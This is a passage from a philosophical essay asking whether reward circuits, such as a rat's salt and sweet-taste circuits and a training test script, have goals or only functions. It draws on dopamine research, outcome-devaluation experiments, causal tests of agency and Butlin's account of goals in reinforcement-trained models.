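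In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking backward from a reward to its cause, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In the standard theory, animals look forward from a cue to the reward it predicts. The two theories often predict the same dopamine response, so the researchers looked for cases in which they differ. In one, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. If dopamine signaled prediction errors, its release in response to the drops should not have grown as the mice got used to them, but it did. The researchers concluded that dopamine in this pathway conveys causal associations and not reward prediction errors.

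In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues described a dopamine signal that does not depend on reward. Their mice had to move left or right depending on the sound they heard. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine followed an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal did and what it usually did in that situation. If a mouse moves left 60% of the time after a certain sound, moving left produces an error of 0.4. If it moves left 95% of the time, the error is only 0.05. This signal strengthens the link between a sound and whatever action follows it, whether or not the action is rewarded. A mouse with only this signal could not learn which side is rewarded. But when a reward prediction error leads the mouse to choose the better action, the action prediction error turns that choice into a stable habit.

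Some of the variety among dopamine neurons may be compatible with the standard theory. In one task, mice ran down a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and got a reward for turning towards the side with more towers. As the mice ran, some dopamine neurons responded to position, others to the direction of view and others to towers on one side. Nearly all of them responded to the reward. We should expect this pattern if each neuron receives only part of the information about the situation and computes the prediction error for that part, so that the whole error is the sum across neurons. The responses to towers fit this idea, because they were stronger when a tower appeared on the side that already had more, which made a reward more likely.

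Because that idea centres on reward, it doesn't account for a signal that strengthens actions regardless of reward, or for rats' use of dopamine to link two neutral cues. The safest interpretation is that dopamine neurons in different places send different teaching signals, one of which is reward prediction error. Identifying what triggers any of these signals doesn't establish what it means.

### What a list of inputs and outputs captures

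The rats at the salt lever did the right thing in a bodily state they had never been in. This might seem more than an input-output mechanism could manage. But the state was new only to the rats. Their ancestors had often run short of salt, and evolution could build a response to the shortage into a circuit that had never yet had to use it. A short table covers all three levers:

| Taste the rat predicts | Sodium in the body | Signal |
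|---|---|---|
| Salt | Normal | Negative |
| Salt | Low | Positive |
| Sugar | Normal or low | Positive |
| None | Normal or low | None |

The real table would also need columns for how much salt the rat has recently tasted and how strongly it predicts the taste, which depends on what it has learned and how soon the taste is due. With those columns, the table also accounts for the failures. A decerebrate rat has no forebrain to supply predictions, so it responds only to what is already in its mouth. The thirsty rats had a circuit that rewards drinking, but if Byrnes is right, the prediction of a drink never reached it.

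Inputs, outputs and some memory are enough to explain all of these results for the innate part of the circuit. The experiments don't rule out something more, because none of them broke the link between the circuit's signal and its usual result long enough to show whether the circuit would adjust. Robinson and Berridge came closest, by presenting the salt lever ten times without any salt. The rats kept approaching it, sometimes more eagerly than at first.

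## Test whether a system steers toward an outcome

The rats at the salt lever were seeking salt, but that doesn't mean the circuit that made the lever attractive was seeking anything. To find out, we need a test for steering that can be applied to both circuits and rats. Engineers proposed a lenient test in the 1940s, and animal psychologists and AI researchers have since proposed stricter ones.

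### Feedback toward a target

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) turned this idea into a definition. It calls behaviour purposeful, in the strict sense, if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object's distance from a goal determines its next action, which reduces that distance.

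A torpedo that homes in on a ship passes this test. A clock fails because its hands aren't moving towards any final state, even though somebody built it for a purpose and it moves in an orderly way. A gun also fails, because people can fire it at random. The behaviour must also be active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for it, so a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl doesn't count.

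A thermostat connected to a furnace passes. The salt circuit also passes, as part of a larger loop. When sodium runs low, the circuit makes salt rewarding, the rat consumes some, and the HSD2 neurons become less active again. The test script fails. It measures an error by checking whether the model's list differs from the expected one, but the error doesn't change what the script does next.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition is vague, because it covers any behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that their notion of behaviour is also very broad, since it includes a motionless object with other things moving around it.

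A bigger problem is that a thermostat's feedback can correct for disturbances to the temperature, but not for a change in the effect of its own output. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the furnace for longer. But if someone replaces the furnace with an air conditioner wired to the same switch, the thermostat will keep it running as the room gets colder.

### Making the food worthless

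Unlike a homing torpedo, which senses its target all the way, a rat pressing a lever for food it can't see has to rely on what it has learned. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues devised a test of whether such a rat presses the lever to get the food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first experiment, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then repeatedly made some of the rats ill after they had eaten pellets, until they ate fewer. When these rats were returned to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that had eaten the pellets and fallen ill at unrelated times.

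During this last stage, the lever delivered nothing. If it had delivered pellets, the rats could have slowed down because they learned that pressing now produced something nasty. Without pellets, they could have slowed down only by combining two things they already knew, that the lever produced pellets and that pellets were now bad. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

A companion test breaks the link between the action and the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the rat presses less once the experimenter gives it the food whether it presses or not. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* sets out the traditional standard that an action is goal-directed only if it depends on both the current value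 of the outcome and the causal link between the action and the outcome.

Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails badly. In 1986, the psychologist Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so a chick could reach the food only by running away from it. The chicks kept chasing the cup.

Habits also fail the test. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes habits as actions that animals perform automatically, without the goal in mind, and explains that an action can become a habit with enough practice. Dickinson found that making the food worthless reduced lever pressing in rats with a little training but not in rats with a lot. A rat could therefore pass the test early in training and fail it later.

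Even a goal-directed rat can appear to fail such a test. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They made half the rats ill straight afterwards and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water on offer, the rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats also cut back on the first action if they had tasted the sugar water again since their illness. An experimenter who measured only the first action, and didn't let the rats taste the sugar water again, would have concluded that the rats weren't acting to get it.

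These tests are harder to apply to a thermostat. Turning down the dial is like making warmth less valuable. Although the furnace shuts off at once, this isn't a clear pass, because the dial is part of the switching rule and the thermostat doesn't combine the new setting with any knowledge of what furnaces do. Breaking the link between calling for heat and getting it gives a clearer result. If the furnace is out of order, the thermostat keeps calling for heat as long as the room is cold.

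The rats at the salt lever passed a reversed devaluation test, in which the outcome became more valuable. But the salt circuit supplied that new value, so the result is evidence about the rat, not the circuit. To test the circuit, an experimenter would have to break the link between a salty taste and a supply of sodium. Marvin Nachman came close in 1963, using rats without adrenal glands, which constantly lose sodium. He offered them lithium chloride, which tastes much like table salt to a rat. They drank it readily, although it contains no sodium and makes rats ill. We would expect this if the circuit responds to the taste and not to what the taste leads to, but it isn't proof, since an animal seeking sodium could be fooled by the same taste.

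The test script fails both tests. If the engineers decide they no longer need a sorting function, or if they disconnect the script from training, it will still give 1 to every program that passes.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) generalise the idea of a broken link. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any valve, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't get bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would pick a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

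"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse on the middle square of three, with ice on the floor. The mouse heads left or right, and with probability 0.75 it ends up where it was heading. Otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. We can then change how slippery the ice is, where the cheese is likely to be, or both.

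| Chance of going where it heads | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An agent that wants cheese will head right in the top and bottom rows and left in the two middle rows. A clockwork mouse that always heads right does just as well in the top row, so someone who watched only that row couldn't tell them apart.

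Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about each change through repeated trials. In this respect their causal test is easier than Dickinson's devaluation test, which gives the rat no chance to relearn. The corridor learner from the first section fails the devaluation test because it sets out again on the next run after finding the dish empty. But the values of all three squares fall to 0 by the end of run 7, so it passes the causal test if we give it time.

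Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of its history we include. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known how the heater would work, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because training in a different world would produce a different policy, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

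That last conclusion needs a qualification for language models. A model with fixed weights will often choose a different command if it is told in its prompt that the usual one now deletes files. The test is meant to detect this kind of adaptation, in which the response to the same request changes with what the model has just read.

To apply the causal test to the salt circuit, we have to treat the circuit's signals as its actions. Suppose an experimenter reversed their effect on the rest of the brain, so that a positive signal made behaviour less frequent. A circuit that steered the rat toward salt would switch to negative signals once it had evidence of the change. A circuit that followed a fixed rule would keep sending positive signals for salt, so the rat would avoid salt, and the worsening shortage would make the signals stronger. I expect the salt circuit would follow the fixed rule,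 because nothing in the wiring described so far would let it detect that its signals had the wrong effect, but nobody seems to have run this experiment.

An engineer can easily run the same experiment on the test script by flipping one sign in the training code, so that a score of 1 makes the model less likely to write a similar program again. The script will keep giving 1 to programs that pass, while fewer and fewer of the model's programs do.

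A system can pass the causal test without our knowing which outcome it is after. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Similarly, if a sodium-starved rat is pressing a lever that clicks and delivers salt, it would presumably stop if it got salt without pressing, but not if it heard the clicks without pressing.

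Kenton and colleagues also point out that their results depend on which variables the researcher includes. A researcher using their method who leaves the cheese out of the model of the mouse will conclude that the mouse's goal is to be on a certain square.

### Dennett's intentional stance

People rarely run experiments before they say that a system wants something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that they are usually predicting what it will do. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits and the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance, or from what its designers built it to do, which he called the design stance. We can also take the *intentional stance* and treat the computer "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. We then work out what a player who wanted to win would do, and expect the computer to do that. For a good chess computer,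 this is by far the quickest method.

On this view, a system can have a goal without an inner state that represents it. Dennett quoted a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was accurate and useful, although no line of the program contained that instruction.

Almost anything can pass if the test only requires that we could describe it as an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) works out when a machine's internal states are consistent with the beliefs of an agent solving a decision problem with incomplete information. Even a machine with no outputs can qualify, with actions that exist only in the interpretation. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that the formal conditions for such an interpretation are fairly weak, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether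 it is possible in principle to separate agents from non-agents.

A more informative test is whether the agent description fits the system's behaviour better than a rival description. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare the hypothesis that a system is a *device*, whose behaviour follows from a mapping of inputs to outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an *agent*, whose behaviour follows, apart from occasional mistakes, from optimising some function. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does.

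They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covers every rule that picks a move based on the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it, more than 100 trillion rules in all. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, its path was over 200 million times as probable if it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times as probable if it was an agent. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, but the odds still favoured the agent hypothesis by nearly 100,000 to 1 because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

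Orseau and colleagues also describe a triangle that follows the walls. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its path better than any of the four goals, although the triangle can look as if it wants to avoid the walls.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reports testing the method only in small grids like this one. Kenton and colleagues' deeper objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does. The rock in the pipe does what an agent trying to block the pipe would do, so the method may count it as an agent. To tell the rock from an agent, someone has to change the pipe and see whether the rock adapts.

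### Ten new situations or one situation ten times

A simplified version of the comparison shows why new situations matter so much. Suppose a system faces ten new situations, each with two options, and always picks the option that serves a particular goal. A fairly reliable agent with that goal picks correctly in each situation with probability 0.9. An arbitrary lookup table has a fixed entry for each situation, and each entry is equally likely to be right or wrong.

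| Evidence | Probability for the agent | Probability for the table | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct choices in ten new situations | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | about 357 |
| Ten correct choices in one repeated situation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The bottom row assumes that both systems repeat their choice when the situation repeats, so the last nine choices add no evidence. If the agent could instead err independently on each repeat, its probability would be 0.35, and the repeats would slightly favour the table. If we start from even odds, we become about 99.7% confident that the system is an agent after ten new situations, but only 64% confident after one situation repeated ten times.

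The same arithmetic also explains why a thermostat is hard to classify. Orseau and colleagues call it a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A thermostat meets only two situations, too cold and warm enough, so the ratio can never rise above 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, however long we watch it.

This comparison has a serious weakness for reward circuits, because its rival hypothesis is an *arbitrary* table, and evolution and engineers don't fill in tables at random. If selection has already made 90% of the entries correct, the table hypothesis predicts ten successes as well as the agent hypothesis does, and the ratio falls to 1. So the situations have to be new to whatever process produced the table. Sodium shortage was new to the laboratory rats but not to their ancestors, so the salt lever result is weak evidence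 about whether the circuit steers. Lithium chloride in a drinking bottle was probably new to both, and the rats drank it.

The test script gives a score of 1 to the program that just returns "1, 2, 3", which is strong evidence that the script isn't trying to get the model to write a real sorting function.

### Purpose as the shortest description

We can also express the ratio of 357 as a saving in description length. A table of ten two-way choices takes 10 bits to write down. If we already know the goal, we only have to record the agent's possible slips, and ten correct choices then take about 1.5 bits. The saving is about 8.5 bits, and 2 to the power of 8.5 is roughly 357. But we also have to state the goal, so the agent description is shorter overall only if that takes fewer than 8.5 extra bits.

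*Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* discusses a broader version of this idea, from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He suggests that a thing has a purpose when the shortest program that generates it works by picking the option that scores highest on some objective, subject to constraints. In one of his examples, the weights of a neural network trained to play Go look like a huge list of arbitrary numbers, but "the weights of a network of this size that do best at Go" briefly describes much of what is in them, leaving only random noise to fill in.

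Wentworth also applied the idea to another speaker's example, a pile of driftwood whose pieces fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. Someone could have produced it by spending decades collecting the pieces, and "the pieces that fit together best" is a much shorter description than a list of their shapes. If the pieces drift apart along the beach, that description saves less and less, until the wood looks like any other driftwood.

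The speaker who had suggested the driftwood objected that a rock is also easy to compress if you know the laws of physics and how the rock formed, yet it has no purpose. Wentworth replied that the test is how much *further* the argmax shortens the description, given everything we already know. The answer depends on the observer, because people with different background knowledge will find different descriptions short. But given that knowledge, how much an objective shortens the description is a matter of fact.

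This is a good test of whether something has been optimised, but it can't show whether it steers. The driftwood passes even though it doesn't steer. The salt circuit might well pass too, because "whatever rewards keep a rat's sodium up" could be a short description of a complicated set of connections. Passing would be evidence about the process that shaped the circuit, just as a Go network's weights are evidence about its training.

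### Scoring an outcome and steering toward it

A teacher who marks a spelling test by the answer key gives 6 out of 10 for six correct answers. Another teacher gives a discouraged pupil 8 for the same answers, hoping the pupil will keep trying. Only the second teacher chooses the score for its effect on the pupil. The test script scores like the first teacher, while a language model acting as judge could score like either.

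A reward circuit can look as if it steers because its rule contains a target. The homeostatic formula for reward, for example, measures how much closer a meal brings the body to its set points, but it has no term for the reward's effect on the animal's behaviour. A circuit that followed the formula would give the same reward whether a rat learned quickly, slowly or not at all.

The circuit can still be part of a system that steers toward an outcome. When a rat's usual lever stops delivering salt, the rat looks for salt elsewhere, because the circuit still rewards salt and learning changes how the rat tries to get it.

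| Part | If the part's own output had the opposite effect | The larger loop | If the usual behaviour stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | It would keep cooling a cold room | Thermostat, furnace and room | Nothing would adapt until someone repaired it |
| Salt circuit | It would probably keep rewarding salt | Circuit, rat and body | The rat would try other ways to get salt |
| Test script | It would keep giving 1 to passing programs | Script, training algorithm and model | Further training would favour other programs that pass |

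A standard reinforcement learning design divides the work in a similar way. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, a *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, responding only to those estimates, picks the action with the highest one. Training adjusts the critic to make its estimates accurate, so a correct forecast of a low reward is as good as a correct forecast of a high one. Neither component has the job of changing the world to get more reward, but together they do this. Kenton and colleagues warn that a researcher who draws the diagram with the critic as the only agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

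Some circuits in the hypothalamus regulate the body without needing a learning system. When a rat gets cold, cells in and around the preoptic area make it shiver, burn fat for heat and narrow the blood vessels in its tail. When the rat gets hot, the vessels widen. This reflex holds body temperature fairly steady, so it passes the feedback test on its own.

Like the thermostat, the reflex fails the stricter tests because it responds to the temperature at its sensors. In 1938, Horace Magoun and colleagues warmed this part of the brain in cats, and the cats began to pant and sweat although the rest of the body wasn't hot. Similarly, a thermostat will shut off the heating in a cold house if someone holds a match under it.

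The same region can also affect learned behaviour. Evelyn Satinoff reported in 1964 that rats which had learned to press a bar for warmth from a heat lamp pressed it more when she cooled this part of the brain. So one group of sensors can both drive a reflex and affect what an animal finds worth doing. The hypothalamus literally regulates temperature through the reflex, but the experiment doesn't show that it wants the rat to press the bar. That claim would need evidence that the hypothalamus would change its signals if they stopped leading to pressing.

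### Can part of an animal want anything?

Some philosophers would say that these tests are irrelevant. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that only a whole animal can want, believe or decide. They call applying such words to a part the *mereological fallacy* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). Their argument is about what the words mean. We learn to use "wants" from what people and animals do, such as looking for food and being pleased to find it. A brainstem can't look for food or be pleased, so nothing could count as evidence that it wants food. For Bennett and Hacker, "the brainstem wants the rat to eat" is therefore meaningless rather than false.

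Dennett replied that he had drawn a similar line in 1969, between explaining a person and explaining a person's parts. But he denied that the meanings of "wants" and "believes" rule out applying them to the parts. He thought scientists had to discover whether parts of a brain behave enough like agents for such words to be useful. In his view they often do, in a weaker sense, and this helps explain people. We can divide a person's abilities among simpler parts that only "sort of" believe and want things, then keep dividing until the parts are so simple that a machine could replace them.

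The philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further in *Pieces of Mind* (2018), arguing that many psychological words apply literally to much simpler things than people, including fruit flies and even neurons. Scientists model some human decisions as evidence building up to a threshold, and the same mathematics fits fruit flies choosing between smells. In her view, this is a discovery about what deciding is, and we should no longer treat the human case as the standard that everything else must resemble.

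Dennett and Figdor make the stronger case, at least as a guide to research. We can test whether a circuit changes its signals when they stop having their usual effect, and no such experiment could help decide whether the circuit has goals if word usage alone settled that question. Bennett and Hacker could also accept the test, but they would object to calling the result "wanting".

But neither reply shows that the salt circuit wants anything. Dennett's approach supports using the word "wants" only where it helps us predict behavior, and we can predict this circuit's behavior just as well from a short table of tastes and sodium levels. Figdor's approach requires a scientific model of wanting that fits the circuit. A model of prediction errors might justify saying that some neurons "predict" reward, but a neuron can predict reward without doing anything to bring it about.

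## Ask what a reward circuit is for

Even if the salt circuit doesn't steer toward an outcome, it seems to be *for* something. A biologist would say its function is to get a rat short of sodium to take in salt, and would call a circuit that did the opposite defective. This sounds close to saying the circuit has a goal. Whether the two claims are close depends on what functions are, and philosophers disagree about that.

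### Functions from selection

A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only the first is its function. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that results from its being there and is also the reason it is there. This definition explains the difference, since people have noses because noses let in air, not because they hold up glasses.

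Wright's definition covers too much. Christopher Boorse imagined a hose that leaks poisonous gas. The fumes overcome everyone who tries to mend it, so the hose keeps leaking. The leak is there because it poisons people, but poisoning them isn't its function.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a history of selection. On their *selected effects* theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The encyclopedia entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Neander's definition, which is roughly that an organ's function is to do what organs of its type did that helped its owner's ancestors reproduce and so led selection to favour the genes behind it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon criticise the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (2023), but they call it the most widely accepted of the theories that define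 function by history.

For example, one reward circuit makes sweet tastes rewarding. Animals with such a circuit ate more sugary food than animals without one, got more energy and left more offspring. On the selected effects theory, the circuit is therefore for getting animals to eat sugary food. This history also explains why rats have the circuit today. The explanation relies on meals that earlier rats ate, so it doesn't require future meals to cause the circuit.

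A part's history can also give it a function that it can no longer perform. If disease destroyed a rat's taste nerves, its sweet-taste circuit would still be for rewarding sugar, and it would be malfunctioning. Millikan argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that theories which ignore history fail on such cases. But a part can lose its old function. A penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, so some versions of the historical theory count only recent selection.

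### Saccharin

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no calories. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would learn a task to get it. Did the rats' sweet-taste circuit make a mistake?

Selection favoured the circuit because of a chain of effects. A sweet taste produced a reward signal, the signal made the rat eat more of whatever had tasted sweet, and the food supplied energy. Every effect contributed, so we can describe the circuit's function in terms of any of them.

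| What the circuit is for | When the rat drinks saccharin | When disease has destroyed the taste nerves |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding sweet tastes | It succeeds | It fails |
| Getting the rat to consume sweet things | It succeeds | It fails |
| Getting energy into the rat | It fails | It fails |

Even in the bottom row, the two failures are of different kinds. A healthy heart can't circulate blood that has drained out through a severed artery, but no doctor would call the heart diseased. Similarly, a circuit that rewards saccharin is working normally, as it did in the rats' ancestors, but it is responding to a sweetener they never encountered. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* describes the human taste for sugar and fat in a similar way. That taste once led people to scarce and vital food, and it hasn't changed now that such food is plentiful and often harmful.

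So the circuit didn't malfunction, and whether it failed depends on which link we call its function. To say that it *erred* is a further claim, because an error in the ordinary sense requires a signal with a meaning, such as "this is food", that could be false.

### Functions without a history

Robert Cummins proposed the *causal role* theory of function in 1975. On this theory, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole system that we want to explain, regardless of the part's history. For example, the heart functions as a pump when we are explaining how the body moves food and oxygen around.

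On this theory, the answer to the saccharin question depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. For a psychologist studying how a rat learns a maze for saccharin, the circuit's function is to make correct turns more common, and it succeeds. A nutritionist studying how the rat feeds itself would say the circuit's function is to direct the rat to energy, which it fails to do with saccharin.

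Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, objects that this theory makes functions depend on what observers find interesting and gives things far too many functions. Mist helps to produce rainbows, for example, but meteorologists wouldn't call that its function. Malfunction is also hard to explain under this theory. If a part's functions are among the things it can do, a broken part has lost its function, so it can't be failing to perform it.

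We can use different theories of function for different questions. Selected effects explain why rats have this circuit, and causal roles describe what it does in a rat. Only the question of why rats have it gives us a standard by which a circuit can be defective. Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, argues that even a single discipline should use several concepts of function.

### Functions from learning

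Natural selection acts over generations, so it can't directly give a function to a behavior a rat has just learned. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, extends the theory to learned behavior. Suppose a rat tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and only the lever brings food. The rat comes to pull the lever more often than it runs or jumps. Garson says that lever-pulling now has the function of producing food, because that effect explains why it persisted when the other behaviors didn't.

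Brain connections can acquire functions in the same way, without making copies of themselves. In a normal kitten, most cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. If experimenters cover one eye from birth, most of the cells come to respond only to the other. If they cover both eyes, the cells keep their connections to both, so disuse alone can't explain the loss. The connections from the open eye must be displacing those from the covered eye. In Garson's view, the surviving connections have the function of carrying information from the open eye, because doing so is why they survived.

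Critics reply that this gives functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness isn't *for* resisting the waves. Garson answers that the rocks don't compete, since one rock's survival doesn't affect the others. Neander then suggests a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson responds that each member of a genuine population affects the chances of many others, while a rock affects only the few it touches. This rescues the theory, although the distinction between a pile and a population looks somewhat ad hoc.

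If Garson is right, a reward circuit gives the behaviour it trains functions that can differ from its own. When a rat learns to press a lever for saccharin, the pressing acquires the function of producing saccharin. It fulfils that function even though, according to the bottom row of the table, the circuit that trained it fails to fulfil the one evolution gave it. Not every effect on behaviour is a function. Rats will eagerly stimulate dopamine neurons in their own midbrains if an experimenter provides the means, and Garson treats this as an accident of how the neurons work.

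The extension to machine learning is less secure. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that a model's weights get their function from their role in reducing the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts the usual training method, gradient descent, as a form of selection, though it concedes that the method doesn't try changes at random. But gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, and the weights in it don't have to outlast rivals. Garson denies that brain connections gain new functions just by growing stronger when cells fire together, because this involves no competition. The same objection seems to apply here. To attribute functions to trained weights, we probably need a broader principle, such as Nicholas Shea's view that learning from feedback can create functions by itself.

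The test script's purpose is clear, because engineers wrote it to tell working programs from broken ones. Yet it gives a full score to a program that only returns "1, 2, 3", much as the rat's circuit responds to saccharin, even though nothing in the script is broken.

### From having a function to having a goal

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses the heart to show that having a function isn't enough for agency. A heart can do its job well or badly, but it isn't an agent and has no goals. To find out what it lacks, Butlin starts with a theory from the philosopher Fred Dretske.

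Dretske wanted to know how an animal's thoughts could help explain its behavior, when nerve impulses already explain how its muscles move. His answer separates two kinds of cause, which Lockery and Stich (1989) illustrate in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* with a thermostat that opens a garage door. On a hot day, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, and the door opens. The heat is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is what led someone to connect the thermostat to the door. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house. The structuring cause explains why heat opens the door rather than ringing the doorbell.

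Learning can give something a function, as an owner can. Suppose a lever gives a rat food only when a light is on. Before training, some state of the rat's brain already occurs whenever the light is on. In Dretske's terms, the state *indicates* the light, but it has no effect on the rat's paws. After enough rewarded presses, it makes the rat press. Learning selects this state rather than another because it occurs when the light is on. Dretske concludes that the state now has the function of indicating the light and amounts to a simple belief that the light is on. The press is an action because what the state indicates helps to explain why it causes pressing.

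Butlin puts the theory as three conditions:

1. An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

An innate sweet-taste circuit meets the first condition but not the second, because evolution rather than learning made the connection. Daniel Dennett asked why that should matter, if evolution or an engineer can match states to outputs as well as learning can. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this is not a full justification.

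Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's theory is still too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigns every category a probability, receives the correct label and adjusts its weights. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connects this pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

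According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to how its outputs affect later inputs. Labelling one picture "panda" has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an output usually changes the next input, and an action that brings no immediate reward may be valuable because of what it makes possible. The corridor learner gets no reward for stepping from square 1 to square 2, but it learns to value the step because food lies further on. Butlin therefore adds that the learning process must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that it must respond to how outputs affect later inputs and work to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of steps.

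This means that a system's history determines whether it is an agent. For example, one network might learn to play Atari games through reinforcement learning, while engineers train a second only to copy the first one's moves. Even if the two play identically, Butlin counts the first as an agent and the second as a mimic, because the second learned to match moves without learning what they lead to. The first remains an agent even after its training stops. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about policies that have finished training, because they asked whether a policy would adapt if the world changed, while Butlin asks how it came about.

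Butlin's sense of "goal" is also weaker than the one in Dickinson's experiments. The corridor learner has a goal in Butlin's sense, although it sets out again for a dish it has just found empty. Butlin says his account isn't meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, so a system can have such a goal and still fail the devaluation test.

### The circuit and the learner it trains

By Butlin's standard, a rat that learns from reward has goals, while the innate circuit that rewards it has only a function. The claim about the rat is secure, but the claim about the circuit is less secure than it looks. The circuit's signals affect its later inputs, since rewarding a sweet taste leads to more sweet tastes. Natural selection also shaped the circuit according to how whole lives turned out. This is a little like Monte Carlo control, a reinforcement learning method that Butlin accepts as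 enough for agency. Monte Carlo control repeats a task many times and averages the total reward that followed each action, without predicting which situation the action would lead to.

On this theory, the circuit therefore lacks goals because of the learning requirement, which Butlin borrows from Dretske and doesn't fully defend. Without that requirement, it is hard to explain why a sweet-taste circuit would have goals when a shivering reflex doesn't. That is a good reason to keep the requirement, although it depends on our confidence that reflexes have no goals.

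The same standard distinguishes the parts of an AI training system that have goals from those that don't. Engineers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Like AlexNet, this model has a function, because it learns to give each answer the right score, but it has no goal, because its scores don't affect which answers it sees next.

Butlin reached the same conclusion in 2022 about language models trained only to predict the next word of existing text. During that training, the model's guess doesn't change the text that follows. For a language model to have goals, he also required training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and some way to evaluate a sequence of outputs. Reinforcement learning on whole answers supplies both, since each token becomes part of the next input and the reward scores the complete answer. A model trained this way can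 have goals in Butlin's sense, though we can't tell from this which goals it has. A smaller model that learned only by copying its answers would have none, even if nobody could tell the two apart in conversation, which makes this sense of "goal" much less useful for predicting what a model will do.

### Do functions depend on goals?

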